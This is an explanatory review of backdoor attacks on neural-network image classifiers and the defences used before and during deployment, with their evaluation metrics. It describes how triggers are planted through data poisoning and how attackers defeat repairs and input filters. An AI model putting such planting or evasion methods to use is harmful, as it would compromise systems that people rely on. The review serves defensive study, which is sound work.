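# Defending neural networks against backdoors before and after deployment: methods, trade-offs and how they are measured

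## Backdoor attacks and what a defender knows at each stage

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, often millions of them. Training adjusts these weights until the network gives the right outputs for a large set of labelled examples. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in such a network. When an input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose, the network gives the output the attacker wants. On other inputs it works normally. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

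Backdoors are a problem because many users do not train their own models. Training takes costly hardware and large labelled datasets, so a user may pay a cloud service to do it or download a trained model from a public repository. Somebody else has then set the weights, and nobody can yet find a backdoor by reading them, as a programmer might by reading source code. A user who distrusts a model can try to repair it before use (a pre-deployment defence), use the inputs it receives in service to filter out attacks or repair the model (a post-deployment defence), or do both. How well either works depends a good deal on what the defender knows at the time.

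### How an attacker makes a BadNet

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave backdoored networks their nickname and describes a simple way to make them. The attacker copies some of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, labels them as the attack requires, adds them to the training set and trains as usual. The design of the network stays the same. Because the network is trained to fit the stamped copies along with the other images, it learns that the trigger is a reliable sign of the attacker's label.

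Gu and colleagues' best-known example uses a dataset of 8,612 images with American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the attackers labelled stop signs with this square as speed-limit signs. The resulting network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, although the squares in its training images had been added digitally.

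A user who checks overall accuracy would hardly notice a loss of 0.7 percentage points. Per-class accuracy shows a larger drop on ordinary speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb. Someone with a clean network to compare against might have become suspicious, but this user has none. The user's test images also contain no yellow squares, so they test only the ordinary behaviour that the attacker took care to preserve. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points across 90 versions of the attack, and in some versions it fell.

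Attacks differ in where they send triggered inputs and in how they poison the training data:

- In an all-to-one attack, every triggered input goes to a single target class, whatever it really shows.
- In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the true class; in the usual version class *i* becomes class *i* + 1, so the network reads a triggered 3 as a 4.
- In a multi-trigger attack, the network responds to several different triggers, which may share one target or have a target each.
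- In a clean-label attack, the attacker stamps the trigger only on training images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong.

### What the defender has to work with

Most research on repairing trained models starts from the same assumptions. *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which proposes a defence for use before and after deployment, sets them out in full. The user obtains a trained model from an untrusted party who controlled the training. The user can see and change every weight but has never seen the training set. They also have a small set of clean validation data, meaning trusted, correctly labelled images without triggers.

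A user may be unable to replace a backdoored model. In *Neural Cleanse*, which presents a method for reconstructing triggers, Wang, Yao and colleagues explain that the task may be too unusual for another supplier to offer a model, and that the user cannot retrain without the original training data. The validation data is a poor substitute. In the face-recognition task that Veldanda and colleagues used, it consisted of nine images for each of 1,283 people, and they report that training a new network on those images alone reduced accuracy by 17%.

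Before deployment, the defender knows everything about the model but nothing about the trigger, which could be a sticker of any shape, in any position, or a colour filter over the whole picture. The defender has to guard against every possible trigger, while the attacker needs only one that works. Some of the most useful measurements are impossible without the trigger. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) measured how much each channel of a network (a set of neurons that detects one feature across the image) changes its output when the trigger appears. This shows almost directly where the backdoor sits, but a defender without the trigger can't measure it, so their defence uses a substitute calculated from the weights. Every repair at this stage similarly relies on a guess about what backdoors have in common.

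After deployment, an attacker who wants to use the backdoor has to show the trigger to the model. The incoming inputs then include examples of the trigger, which the defender lacked before deployment. These examples are mixed with ordinary inputs, and the defender does not know which images carry a trigger, what their correct classes are, or what share of the inputs they make up (it may be zero for months).

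After deployment, the defender still has the model and the validation data, so they have at least as much information as before, but an attack can now cause harm. If a repair fails before deployment, the defender loses only some computing time and can start again from the original weights. Once the model is in a car, the first stop sign with a sticker that triggers the backdoor gives the defender a valuable sample, but it may also cause a crash.

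*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences, sorts them into three groups. Pre-training methods clean the data, in-training methods control the training process so that a backdoor does not take hold, and post-training methods, which make up nearly 60% of the total, start from a finished model. The review also separates offline defences, which run apart from the system's normal operation, from online ones, which must work while it runs. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, instead puts methods that act on incoming inputs in a separate category, the inference stage.

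In these terms, a pre-deployment defence is post-training and offline. A post-deployment defence is post-training and online, which the benchmark calls inference-stage. The match is imperfect because Abad and colleagues also mark several in-training methods as online. Pre-training and in-training methods need the training data or control over training. A user who has downloaded a finished model has neither, so they can only use defences for models that are already trained.

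### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers carry most of the comparison between defences. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly:

CA = correctly classified clean test images ÷ all clean test images

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's chosen output. For an all-to-one attack with target class *t*, *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) gives the standard formula:

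ASR = |{x in D : f(T(x)) = t}| ÷ |D|

Here *D* is the set of test images whose true class is not the target class *t*, *T* is the operation that adds the trigger, and *f* is the model. Suppose a test set has 10 classes with 1,000 images each. Excluding the target class leaves 9,000 images. The tester adds the trigger to all of them, and a repaired model assigns 270 to the target class. The ASR is 270 ÷ 9,000, or 3%.

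Excluding images of the target class matters mainly on small benchmarks such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), which have ten classes each. If a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor were tested on all 10,000 stamped images, it would correctly put the 1,000 images of the target class in that class, and the tester would record an ASR of 10%. The repaired model would score up to 12.7% instead of 3%. With 1,000 classes of equal size, the distortion shrinks to 0.1%.

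Papers differ in which test images they count when measuring attack success. *Partial train and isolate, mitigate backdoor attack* (2024) explicitly removes images from the target class. Wang and colleagues describe adding the trigger to test images and counting how many are classified as the target, but do not mention excluding any. *DHBE* (2023) is stricter than the standard formula and counts only images that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added.

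Even when the attack success rate (ASR) is measured only on non-target images, a clean model will usually score slightly above zero. A clean model with 93% accuracy misclassifies 7% of images, and if these errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.8% of non-target images will land in the target class by accident. The trigger can raise that figure by covering part of the image. In the traffic-sign experiments, the yellow square lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. A model's ASR should therefore be compared with the rate at which a clean model assigns triggered images to the target class, which *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) calls the ASR-Baseline. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also measures both ASR and clean accuracy on the backdoored model and on a matching clean one. An ASR of 3% after repair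 suggests that some of the backdoor remains if the clean model scores 0.8%, but not if the clean model also scores 3%.

The denominator of the attack success rate also has to suit the attack. An all-to-all attack has no single target class to exclude, and it succeeds when a triggered image receives the particular wrong label the attacker assigned to its class. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses a general definition for language models, in which the attacker's chosen output may depend on the input.

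Some attackers restrict the trigger to certain source classes. In *STRIP*, which describes a filter for inputs to a deployed network, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) built a CIFAR-10 network whose trigger was meant to work on only seven classes. It succeeded on 98.2% of triggered images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks, the other two non-target classes. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged over all nine non-target classes would be about 80%, which understates how well the attack works on its source classes.

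A low ASR also does not mean that the model classifies triggered images correctly, so Wu and colleagues report robust accuracy as well, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. If the model assigns 270 of the 9,000 images to the target class and 8,100 to their true class, robust accuracy is 90%. The other 630 images go to other wrong classes. ASR counts these errors as successes for the defence, even though reading a stop sign as a warning sign, for example, could still mislead a driver.

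### Error rates for input filters

A filter rejects certain inputs without changing the model's weights, so researchers usually measure it with a different pair of numbers. Gao and colleagues define the false rejection rate (FRR) as the probability that the filter rejects a clean input, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) as the probability that it accepts a triggered one. Other papers express the same two errors as detection rates. For example, *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports a true positive rate, which corresponds to 1 − FAR, and a false positive rate, which corresponds to FRR.

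To compare a filter with a repaired model, Veldanda and colleagues convert these rates:

ASR with filter = baseline ASR × FAR

CA with filter = baseline CA × (1 − FRR)

One backdoored face-recognition network, with sunglasses as the trigger, had an attack success rate of 99.98% and a clean accuracy of 97.89% without a defense. The STRIP filter, set to reject 5% of clean inputs, let through 7.6% of inputs containing the trigger. With the filter, the attack success rate falls to about 7.6% (99.98% × 0.076), and clean accuracy falls to about 93.0% (97.89% × 0.95) if rejected clean inputs count as errors.

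The second formula counts every rejected clean input as a mistake, which is harsh if a person reviews the rejected inputs and loses only a little time. Both formulas assume that the filter's errors are independent of the model's. If the filter tended to reject clean images that the model would have got wrong anyway, clean accuracy would fall by less. In the sunglasses example, the true clean accuracy could be anywhere from 92.9% to 95%. The assumption hardly matters for ASR in this example, because the attack succeeds on almost every triggered image that passes the filter.

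A defender can choose the FRR in advance by running the filter on clean validation data and setting the threshold so that it rejects, say, 1% of that data. Measuring the resulting FAR requires the trigger, which Gao and colleagues had because they planted the backdoor themselves. On handwritten digits with a small square trigger, they found that lowering the FRR from 3% to 2% and then to 1% raised the FAR from 0.75% to 1.1% and then to 1.85%. Similarly, the defender of a real model can estimate clean accuracy from validation data but needs the trigger to measure ASR.

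## The case for repairing a model before deployment

The main argument for repairing a model before deployment is that the defender does not have to wait for an attack. However, the defender must then work without examples of the trigger.

Early repair is also quick, and the defender does it only once. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) needed a few minutes to retrain each network, while training a large network such as AlexNet from scratch could take more than six days. The repaired model runs as fast as before, because the repair only changes weights or removes neurons, whereas a filter has to examine every input for as long as the model is in service.

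Repair also needs less clean data than it used to. Early methods used thousands of images. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cut one attack's success rate from almost 100% to 4% with 100 images, although clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cut the success rates of common attacks to about 0.5% with ten images.

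Each repair method assumes something about triggers or about how networks store backdoors, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Most repair methods since 2018 were designed to address a weakness in an earlier one.

### Removing neurons that clean images leave inactive

The simplest repair is fine-tuning. The defender continues training the attacker's model on clean images, usually with a small learning rate, so each step changes the weights only slightly. The defender hopes that the backdoor will fade once training no longer includes triggered examples. This assumes that training on clean images changes the weights the backdoor depends on.

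Fine-tuning does not always remove a backdoor. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three backdoored networks, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% for face recognition, but only from 77% to 43.5% for speech recognition and from 99.1% to 92.1% for traffic signs. They attribute the failures to the way neurons learn. In most image classifiers, a neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive, and training does not change its weights while its output is zero. If the neurons that detect the trigger output zero on every clean image, fine-tuning leaves them as the attacker set them.

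Wang and colleagues also found that the effect of retraining on clean images differed between types of backdoor. One pass of training left the attack success rate (ASR) above 93% in four networks with BadNets backdoors. It reduced the ASR to 10.9% and 0% in two networks with Trojan backdoors, where the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular internal neurons.

More aggressive fine-tuning removes more of a model's backdoor but also lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) fine-tuned backdoored models on 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. Doubling the learning rate cut the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks from about 12% to 3%, but raised the average loss of clean accuracy from 3.5 to 7.0 percentage points.

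Liu and colleagues' own method, Fine-Pruning, starts by removing inactive neurons, on the assumption that the backdoor occupies neurons that clean images barely activate. The defender runs clean validation images through the network and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, which combines simple features into more complex ones. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, from the least active up, and checks accuracy after each removal. Once accuracy has dropped by a set amount, the defender stops and fine-tunes the remaining network.

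The first neurons a defender prunes usually affect neither clean nor backdoored inputs. The backdoor neurons are removed next, and the attack success rate (ASR) drops sharply. If the defender continues, they start to remove neurons that the network uses for clean inputs. In the three test networks, ASR dropped sharply after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, which shows how much spare capacity these networks had. When the accuracy loss was limited to 4%, pruning without fine-tuning reduced ASR to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs.

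Liu and colleagues then defeated the pruning step themselves with a pruning-aware attack. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its inactive neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then puts the removed neurons back, adjusted so that they stay inactive. A defender who prunes this network removes these inactive neurons first. On face recognition, clean accuracy had dropped below 23% by the time the ASR began to fall.

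Fine-tuning counters this attack because the attacker has forced the backdoor into neurons that clean images activate, so training on clean images changes those neurons. Pruning and fine-tuning together reduced ASR to 2% for the ordinary speech attack and 0% for the pruning-aware one, while fine-tuning alone left it at 43.5% and 52%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The combination was less effective on the traffic-sign network, where ASR remained at 28.8% and 36.6%, but that attacker was aiming for any wrong answer, so every error on a triggered sign counted as a success.

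This makes Fine-Pruning the better choice against both attacks, but there may be others. Liu and colleagues concede that an attacker could look for starting weights from which fine-tuning leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggest adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must remove the backdoor, because the defender is then effectively training from scratch. Veldanda and colleagues later used noisy images instead.

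Fine-Pruning also did much worse on some other networks. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested it against six attacks and found an average ASR of 67% after repair. They suspect that their network's last convolutional layer had too few neurons, so the same neurons served both clean images and the backdoor. If so, the assumption that the two use different neurons can fail in a small network even when the attacker does nothing to break it.

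### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method by Wang and colleagues, assumes that a backdoor's trigger is small. Turning a picture of a stop sign into a convincing speed-limit sign takes many changed pixels, but a backdoored network can classify the stop sign as a speed-limit sign when only a small yellow square is added. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign clean images of all other classes to it. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

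The search adjusts a pattern Δ, which holds the colours of the candidate trigger, and a mask *m*, which determines where the pattern appears. A clean image *x* becomes:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and 1 replaces it with the pattern. For a class *t*, the defender solves:

min over m, Δ of: loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|, for clean images x

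The first term is small when the network *f* assigns the altered images to class *t*. The second is the sum of the mask's values, so it penalises large triggers. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that the candidate trigger still works on more than 99% of clean images.

After searching every class, the defender compares the sizes of the masks:

anomaly index = |mask size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

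MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. A class is a suspected target if its mask is unusually small and has an index above 2. For example, if the median size is 60 pixels and the MAD is 10, a mask of 15 pixels has an index of 45 ÷ 14.8, or about 3. In Wang and colleagues' tests, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2.

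To remove the backdoor, the defender stamps the reconstructed trigger on some clean images, keeps their correct labels and retrains the network on them. Wang and colleagues used 10% of the original training data for most networks, stamped the trigger on a fifth of these images and trained for one pass. The attack success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six networks. Clean accuracy dropped by at most 3.6 percentage points, and it rose by seven or eight points in the two Trojan networks, whose accuracy the attack had damaged.

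Retraining can work even when the reconstructed trigger is inexact. For one Trojan network, the attacker's trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the search found one of about 311 pixels in a different place. Retraining on this substitute still reduced the ASR of the real trigger to 3.7%. Pruning was less successful. When Wang and colleagues used the substitute to choose which neurons to prune, and pruned 30% of the neurons, the substitute's ASR was only 10.1% but the real trigger's was 87.3%. A defender who had only the substitute would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

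Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that one fixed pattern works on every image and that most classes are not targets. An attacker can violate each of these assumptions. On a traffic-sign task with 43 classes, the masks of target classes no longer stood out from those of clean classes when the trigger was a white square larger than 14 × 14 pixels (about a fifth of the image), or when more than eight classes were targets.

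Wang and colleagues reply that the search still works in the second case, even though the outlier test fails. The defender can skip the test and retrain on a reconstructed trigger for every class. When all 43 classes were targets, this reduced the average ASR to 2.83%. If several triggers share a target, the defender can repeat the procedure, and three rounds brought the ASR of nine such triggers below 5%. The drawback is computing time, since a full search over the 1,283 people in a face-recognition network took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that drops unlikely classes early.

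Triggers that no fixed mask and pattern can describe are harder to defend against. Examples include a slight warping of the image or a pattern that changes from one image to the next. Wu and Wang say they abandoned reconstruction because of such triggers. Even a simple trigger is hard to defend against in an all-to-all attack, where the same square sends each class to a different label. Zeng and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR of such an attack on CIFAR-10 only from 85.0% to 82.9%.

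### Fine-tuning with a teacher

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) does not require the defender to guess the trigger's shape. Li and colleagues assume that ordinary fine-tuning weakens a backdoor at least a little, and that this changes where the network responds most strongly. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean images. This copy, the teacher, stays fixed while the defender trains the original network, the student, to imitate it.

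The student imitates the teacher's attention maps. To calculate a map, the defender takes one layer's output, squares the values of all its channels at each position and adds them up, which gives high values wherever the layer responds strongly. In a backdoored network the map is brightest around the trigger. The student's training minimises:

classification loss + β · Σ ‖A(teacher) − A(student)‖

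Here *A* is an attention map scaled to unit length, the sum runs over several layers, and β sets how closely the student has to follow the teacher.

A partly cleaned teacher can produce a cleaner student. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way each map adds up the outputs of backdoor neurons and ordinary ones. Matching the map can therefore change backdoor neurons that clean images would otherwise leave unchanged, and the student builds on what the teacher has already unlearned. With 5% of the training data, the average ASR over six attacks fell from 99.0% to 7.2%, compared with 37.4% for fine-tuning alone, and clean accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. With 1% of the data, the ASR fell only to 35.9% and clean accuracy fell by 4.7 points.

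The teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the attacker's model, so if the attacker can make the backdoor survive fine-tuning, the teacher will still have it. A defender could instead train a new teacher from scratch on the clean images. When Li and colleagues tried this against a BadNets backdoor, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 4.6%. But the student's clean accuracy also fell, from 85.7% to 74.5%, because the small dataset produced a poor teacher.

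NAD also depends on how the defender varies the training images. Zeng and colleagues ran it with its usual settings on German traffic signs, and one network's clean accuracy dropped from 97.7% to 15.2%. They blame the random mirror flips in the standard procedure. Flips are harmless for images such as cats, but they turn a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign. A defender would notice this failure on validation data and turn off the flips, whereas a surviving backdoor would not show up there.

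In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) criticise NAD for leaving too much of the backdoor in place and reducing accuracy. They also train the student to reproduce the relations between the teacher's attention maps. Across six attacks, they report an ASR up to 94.85% lower than NAD's and clean accuracy up to 3.23% higher.

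### Training against the worst case

Two repair methods from 2021 each use two opposing optimisations. One looks for the perturbation that does the most damage to the network, and the other changes the network to withstand it. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) perturbs the neurons, while Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU) perturbs the images.

ANP began with an observation about sensitivity. Wu and Wang multiplied the weights and biases of each neuron by a factor close to one, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. A backdoored network made more errors than a clean one, and most of them were in favour of the attacker's target class. The disturbance had set off the backdoor without a trigger. ANP therefore assumes that the neurons most sensitive to such disturbances are the ones behind the backdoor. Its objective is:

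min over m of: α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

Here *w* and *b* are the network's weights and biases, and *L* is its loss on clean images. The mask *m* has one value per neuron, from 1 (keep) to 0 (remove), and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's value. The disturbances δ and ξ must stay between −ε and ε. The first term keeps the network accurate, the second makes it robust to the worst disturbance, and α sets the balance between them.

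The algorithm alternates between adjusting the disturbance to raise the loss and adjusting the mask to lower it. After 2,000 rounds, the defender removes every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2 and leaves the other weights unchanged. Wu and Wang think a few hundred images are enough because ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has only 4,810 neurons to mask, compared with about 11 million weights.

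With 500 clean images, ANP reduced ASR on CIFAR-10 to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4% for the sixth. The repair took four minutes and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average. ANP outperformed Fine-Pruning most clearly on the Blend attack, which lays a faint picture over the whole image. ASR was 65.4% after Fine-Pruning and 0.5% after ANP.

One of Wu and Wang's own experiments suggests some caution about their claim that ANP is insensitive to its settings. Against Blend, they searched more thoroughly for the worst disturbance, using ten steps per round instead of one. At the usual limit of ε = 0.4, this made the repair much worse, raising ASR from 0.5% to 31.3%. Their explanation is that a strong enough disturbance makes many ordinary neurons look suspicious too, so the method can no longer distinguish them from the ones that belong to the backdoor.

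An attacker could also try to avoid creating separate backdoor neurons. In DFST, an attack on a network's internal features, the attacker controls how the network represents triggered images as well as how it labels them. Yang and colleagues found that Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, a later pruning method, left 99.9% of this attack in place. ANP also relies on removing some neurons and keeping the rest, so it might fail too, although this result does not prove that it would.

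I-BAU changes the weights themselves and makes an assumption only about the trigger. Zeng and colleagues treat the trigger as a pattern δ of limited size that the attacker adds to every image, and solve:

min over θ of: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

The inner part searches for the one pattern that causes the greatest total loss over all *n* clean images. The outer part adjusts the weights θ so that the network gives the correct labels *y* even when this pattern is present. Because the search covers errors of any kind, the defender does not need to know the target class or assume that there is only one. This is meant to counter attacks that defeat Neural Cleanse by using many targets.

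A simple way to solve the problem is to find the worst pattern, train against it and repeat. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times on the same task and got erratic results. One difficulty is that the worst pattern depends on the weights, so it changes as soon as training changes them. I-BAU adds a term to the update, called the implicit hypergradient, that estimates how the pattern will shift in response. With this term, the attack success rate (ASR) fell quickly and more smoothly, often after a single round, and took about seven seconds on average to drop below 20%. Neural Cleanse took more than six minutes on the same CIFAR-10 task.

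On traffic signs, I-BAU reduced the success rate of all eight single-trigger attacks, including an all-to-all attack, to 5.1% or less. On CIFAR-10, success rates after repair were between 3.4% and 18.3%. Zeng and colleagues consider a result near 10% good enough on CIFAR-10, because random guessing would pick the target class that often. This standard is lenient, because a clean network with 85% accuracy would score only about 1.7% if it spread its errors evenly. Part of the backdoor may therefore have survived.

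I-BAU handles some warping attacks well, even though warping an image seems to violate the assumption that the trigger is a small added pattern. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues found in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* that it cut the ASR of WaNet, one such attack, from 97.6% to 1.3% on CIFAR-10. It did much worse against Blend on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, where Yang and colleagues measured an ASR of 90.4% after repair. The size limit *C* may be the reason, because the faint picture that Blend spreads over an image adds up to a much bigger change in a large photograph than in a small one.

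### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Amula and colleagues presented Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense (PGBD) at ICCV 2025. They assume that a trigger moves an image's internal representation from its true class towards the target class, and that clean images are enough to estimate the direction. For each class, the defender averages the late-layer activations of clean images to get a prototype. Subtracting the prototype of class *c* from that of the target class gives the direction to guard against. The defender then fine-tunes the network with an added penalty on movement in this direction.

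The basic version requires the target class, which Amula and colleagues find with Neural Cleanse. They argue that Neural Cleanse usually identifies the right class even when it reconstructs the wrong trigger. If the defender doubts the result or suspects an all-to-all attack, another version treats each class as the target in turn.

Most of the tests used networks trained with only 1% of images poisoned, where several older repairs struggle. Against a Trojan attack on CIFAR-10, ASR was 99.8% after repair with NAD and 6.8% after PGBD, although PGBD also lowered clean accuracy from 93.0% to 83.6%. Other tests used natural objects as triggers. In a face-recognition network that responded to sunglasses, I-BAU reduced ASR only from 86.2% to 82.9%. PGBD reduced it to 5.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 71.7%, which few users of a face-recognition system would accept.

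An attacker may try to evade such methods by making triggered images resemble clean ones in the network's internal representations. Amula and colleagues tested PGBD on an existing attack designed to do this. With a BadNets trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 98.1% to 0.3% with no loss of accuracy. With a warping trigger, it fell from 93.2% to 0.4%, but clean accuracy dropped by 10.6 percentage points. They attribute these results to PGBD's use of a direction, which does not require triggered images to form a separate cluster. PGBD was weakest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, leaving ASRs of 14% to 21% and reducing clean accuracy by 9 to 16 points.

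Yang and colleagues' Logit Margin Repulsion (LMR), presented at CVPR 2026, reduced accuracy much less in their tests. A logit is the score a network gives a class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. A trigger raises the target class's logit above all others. LMR is based on the assumption that if the target's logit is low enough on clean images, the trigger can no longer make it the highest.

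The defender first has to find the target class. They train a copy of the network to give wrong answers on clean images until its accuracy is close to chance. This disrupts ordinary neurons more than backdoor neurons, so the class the damaged network still favours is probably the target. Yang and colleagues report that this step found the right class in every test.

The defender then trains the original network on clean images from the other classes until the target class's logit is at least 3 below the highest competing logit. This training can harm recognition of the target class. In the last stage, the defender finds the features whose connections to the target class changed most during training, cuts them off and fine-tunes the network briefly to restore accuracy.

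Yang and colleagues compared LMR with older methods on CIFAR-10, giving each defender 1% clean data. The averages in the table cover nine attacks.

| | No defence | Fine-Pruning | NAD | I-BAU | LMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, BadNets | 96.0% | 4.0% | 1.4% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| ASR, Blend | 100% | 9.4% | 3.5% | 17.2% | 0.3% |
| ASR, DFST | 100% | 100% | 91.7% | 24.2% | 0.7% |
| Average ASR | 96.8% | 24.6% | 23.2% | 15.9% | 0.5% |
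| Average clean accuracy | 95.6% | 89.3% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 95.0% |

The older methods still work fairly well against BadNets, the attack that most of their developers had in mind, and do worst against DFST. On ImageNet, LMR reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) over seven attacks from 94.2% to 0.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. It also reduced the average ASR from 99.8% to 0.7% for three backdoors that stay dormant until the user compresses the model.

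These are very good results, but LMR's developers ran the comparison themselves and took the defender's clean images from the test set. Reusing those images probably had little direct effect on the scores, because 1% of the test images cannot change an average much. However, the clean images matched the test images as closely as possible, which a real defender cannot count on.

An attacker can also exploit LMR's reliance on a single target class. LMR's first step picks out only one target, but a network with several triggers may have several, and an all-to-all backdoor has no single target class. The version of PGBD that goes through every class avoids this problem. Against an all-to-all attack, it reduced the average ASR from 85.1% to 1.0% without any loss of clean accuracy.

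## The case for defending a model while it is in use

An attacker has to submit an input containing the trigger to use the backdoor. A defender who waits until the model is in use can therefore check each input for the trigger's effects without guessing what the trigger looks like.

Checking inputs can also protect a model that its user cannot retrain. Every repair needs access to the weights, which a company that buys predictions from an online service does not have, but some filters need only the model's outputs. Filters also leave the model unchanged, so a user who finds one too strict can loosen it or switch it off.

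### Blending inputs with clean images

Gao and colleagues' filter, STRIP, relies on a typical trigger working on almost any image. If a defender blends a clean photograph of a ship with one of a dog, the network usually classifies the blend with low confidence, and the predicted class changes when the defender replaces the dog with something else. If the ship photograph contains a trigger for the class "horse", the network predicts "horse" with high confidence whichever image the defender blends it with.

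To test an input, the defender makes *N* copies, blends each with a different clean image and runs them all through the network. For each copy *n*, the network gives every class *i* a probability *y*. The defender calculates the entropy of these probabilities and averages it over the copies:

H_n = − Σ y_i · log₂ y_i

H = (1/N) · Σ H_n

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability. With ten classes, it peaks at 3.32, when all ten are equally likely. The filter flags an input if *H* is too low. The formula measures how confident the network is about each blend, not whether all the blends receive the same label, but a trigger normally produces both high confidence and matching labels.

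To set the threshold, Gao and colleagues assume that clean images' scores are normally distributed, so a filter that rejects 1% of clean images needs a threshold about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. For one CIFAR-10 network, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, which puts the threshold at about 0.27. All 2,000 triggered images in that test scored below 0.00000001. With 1% false rejections, STRIP caught every triggered image in all five tests except the handwritten-digit test described earlier.

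STRIP also worked against some attacks that cause trouble for Neural Cleanse. In a network with ten triggers, each for a different class, it missed at most 0.1% of triggered images while rejecting 0.5% of clean ones. It made no errors when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole image, but the margin was narrow, with the highest score for a triggered image at 0.0024 and the lowest for a clean one at 0.0035.

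Later tests of STRIP were less favourable. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) tested it on twelve attacks and measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 50%. STRIP scored 99.1% against BadNets, but 47.1% against a fainter Hello Kitty blend and 49.8% against the warping attack WaNet. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) offers a likely explanation, which is that STRIP's own blending can damage the trigger along with the rest of the image.

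An attacker can also train the network to respond to STRIP's blends. Gao and colleagues tried this by adding blended triggered images with random labels to the training set. Clean and triggered inputs then had similar entropy, and the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. They argue that the defender would notice something was wrong because the entropy of clean images was now always above 3.0, close to the maximum. That is true of this attack, but a more careful attacker could aim for entropy near the usual level, which they did not test.

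### Comparing the model with a copy that keeps the backdoor

Xie and colleagues' own filter, BaDExpert, relies on the fact that a network retrained on wrong labels can lose its clean accuracy before it loses a backdoor. The defender copies the suspect model and briefly trains the copy on clean images that are deliberately mislabelled, for example by shifting each label to the next class. With a small learning rate, the copy's clean accuracy drops by about 50 percentage points while its attack success rate hardly changes. Xie and colleagues call this copy the backdoor expert. With a learning rate ten times higher, the copy loses the backdoor too.

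The defender then fine-tunes a second copy on correctly labelled images, which weakens the backdoor and keeps most of the normal behaviour. When an input arrives, the suspect model predicts a class, and the defender checks how much confidence each copy has in that class:

score = confidence of the fine-tuned copy ÷ confidence of the backdoor expert

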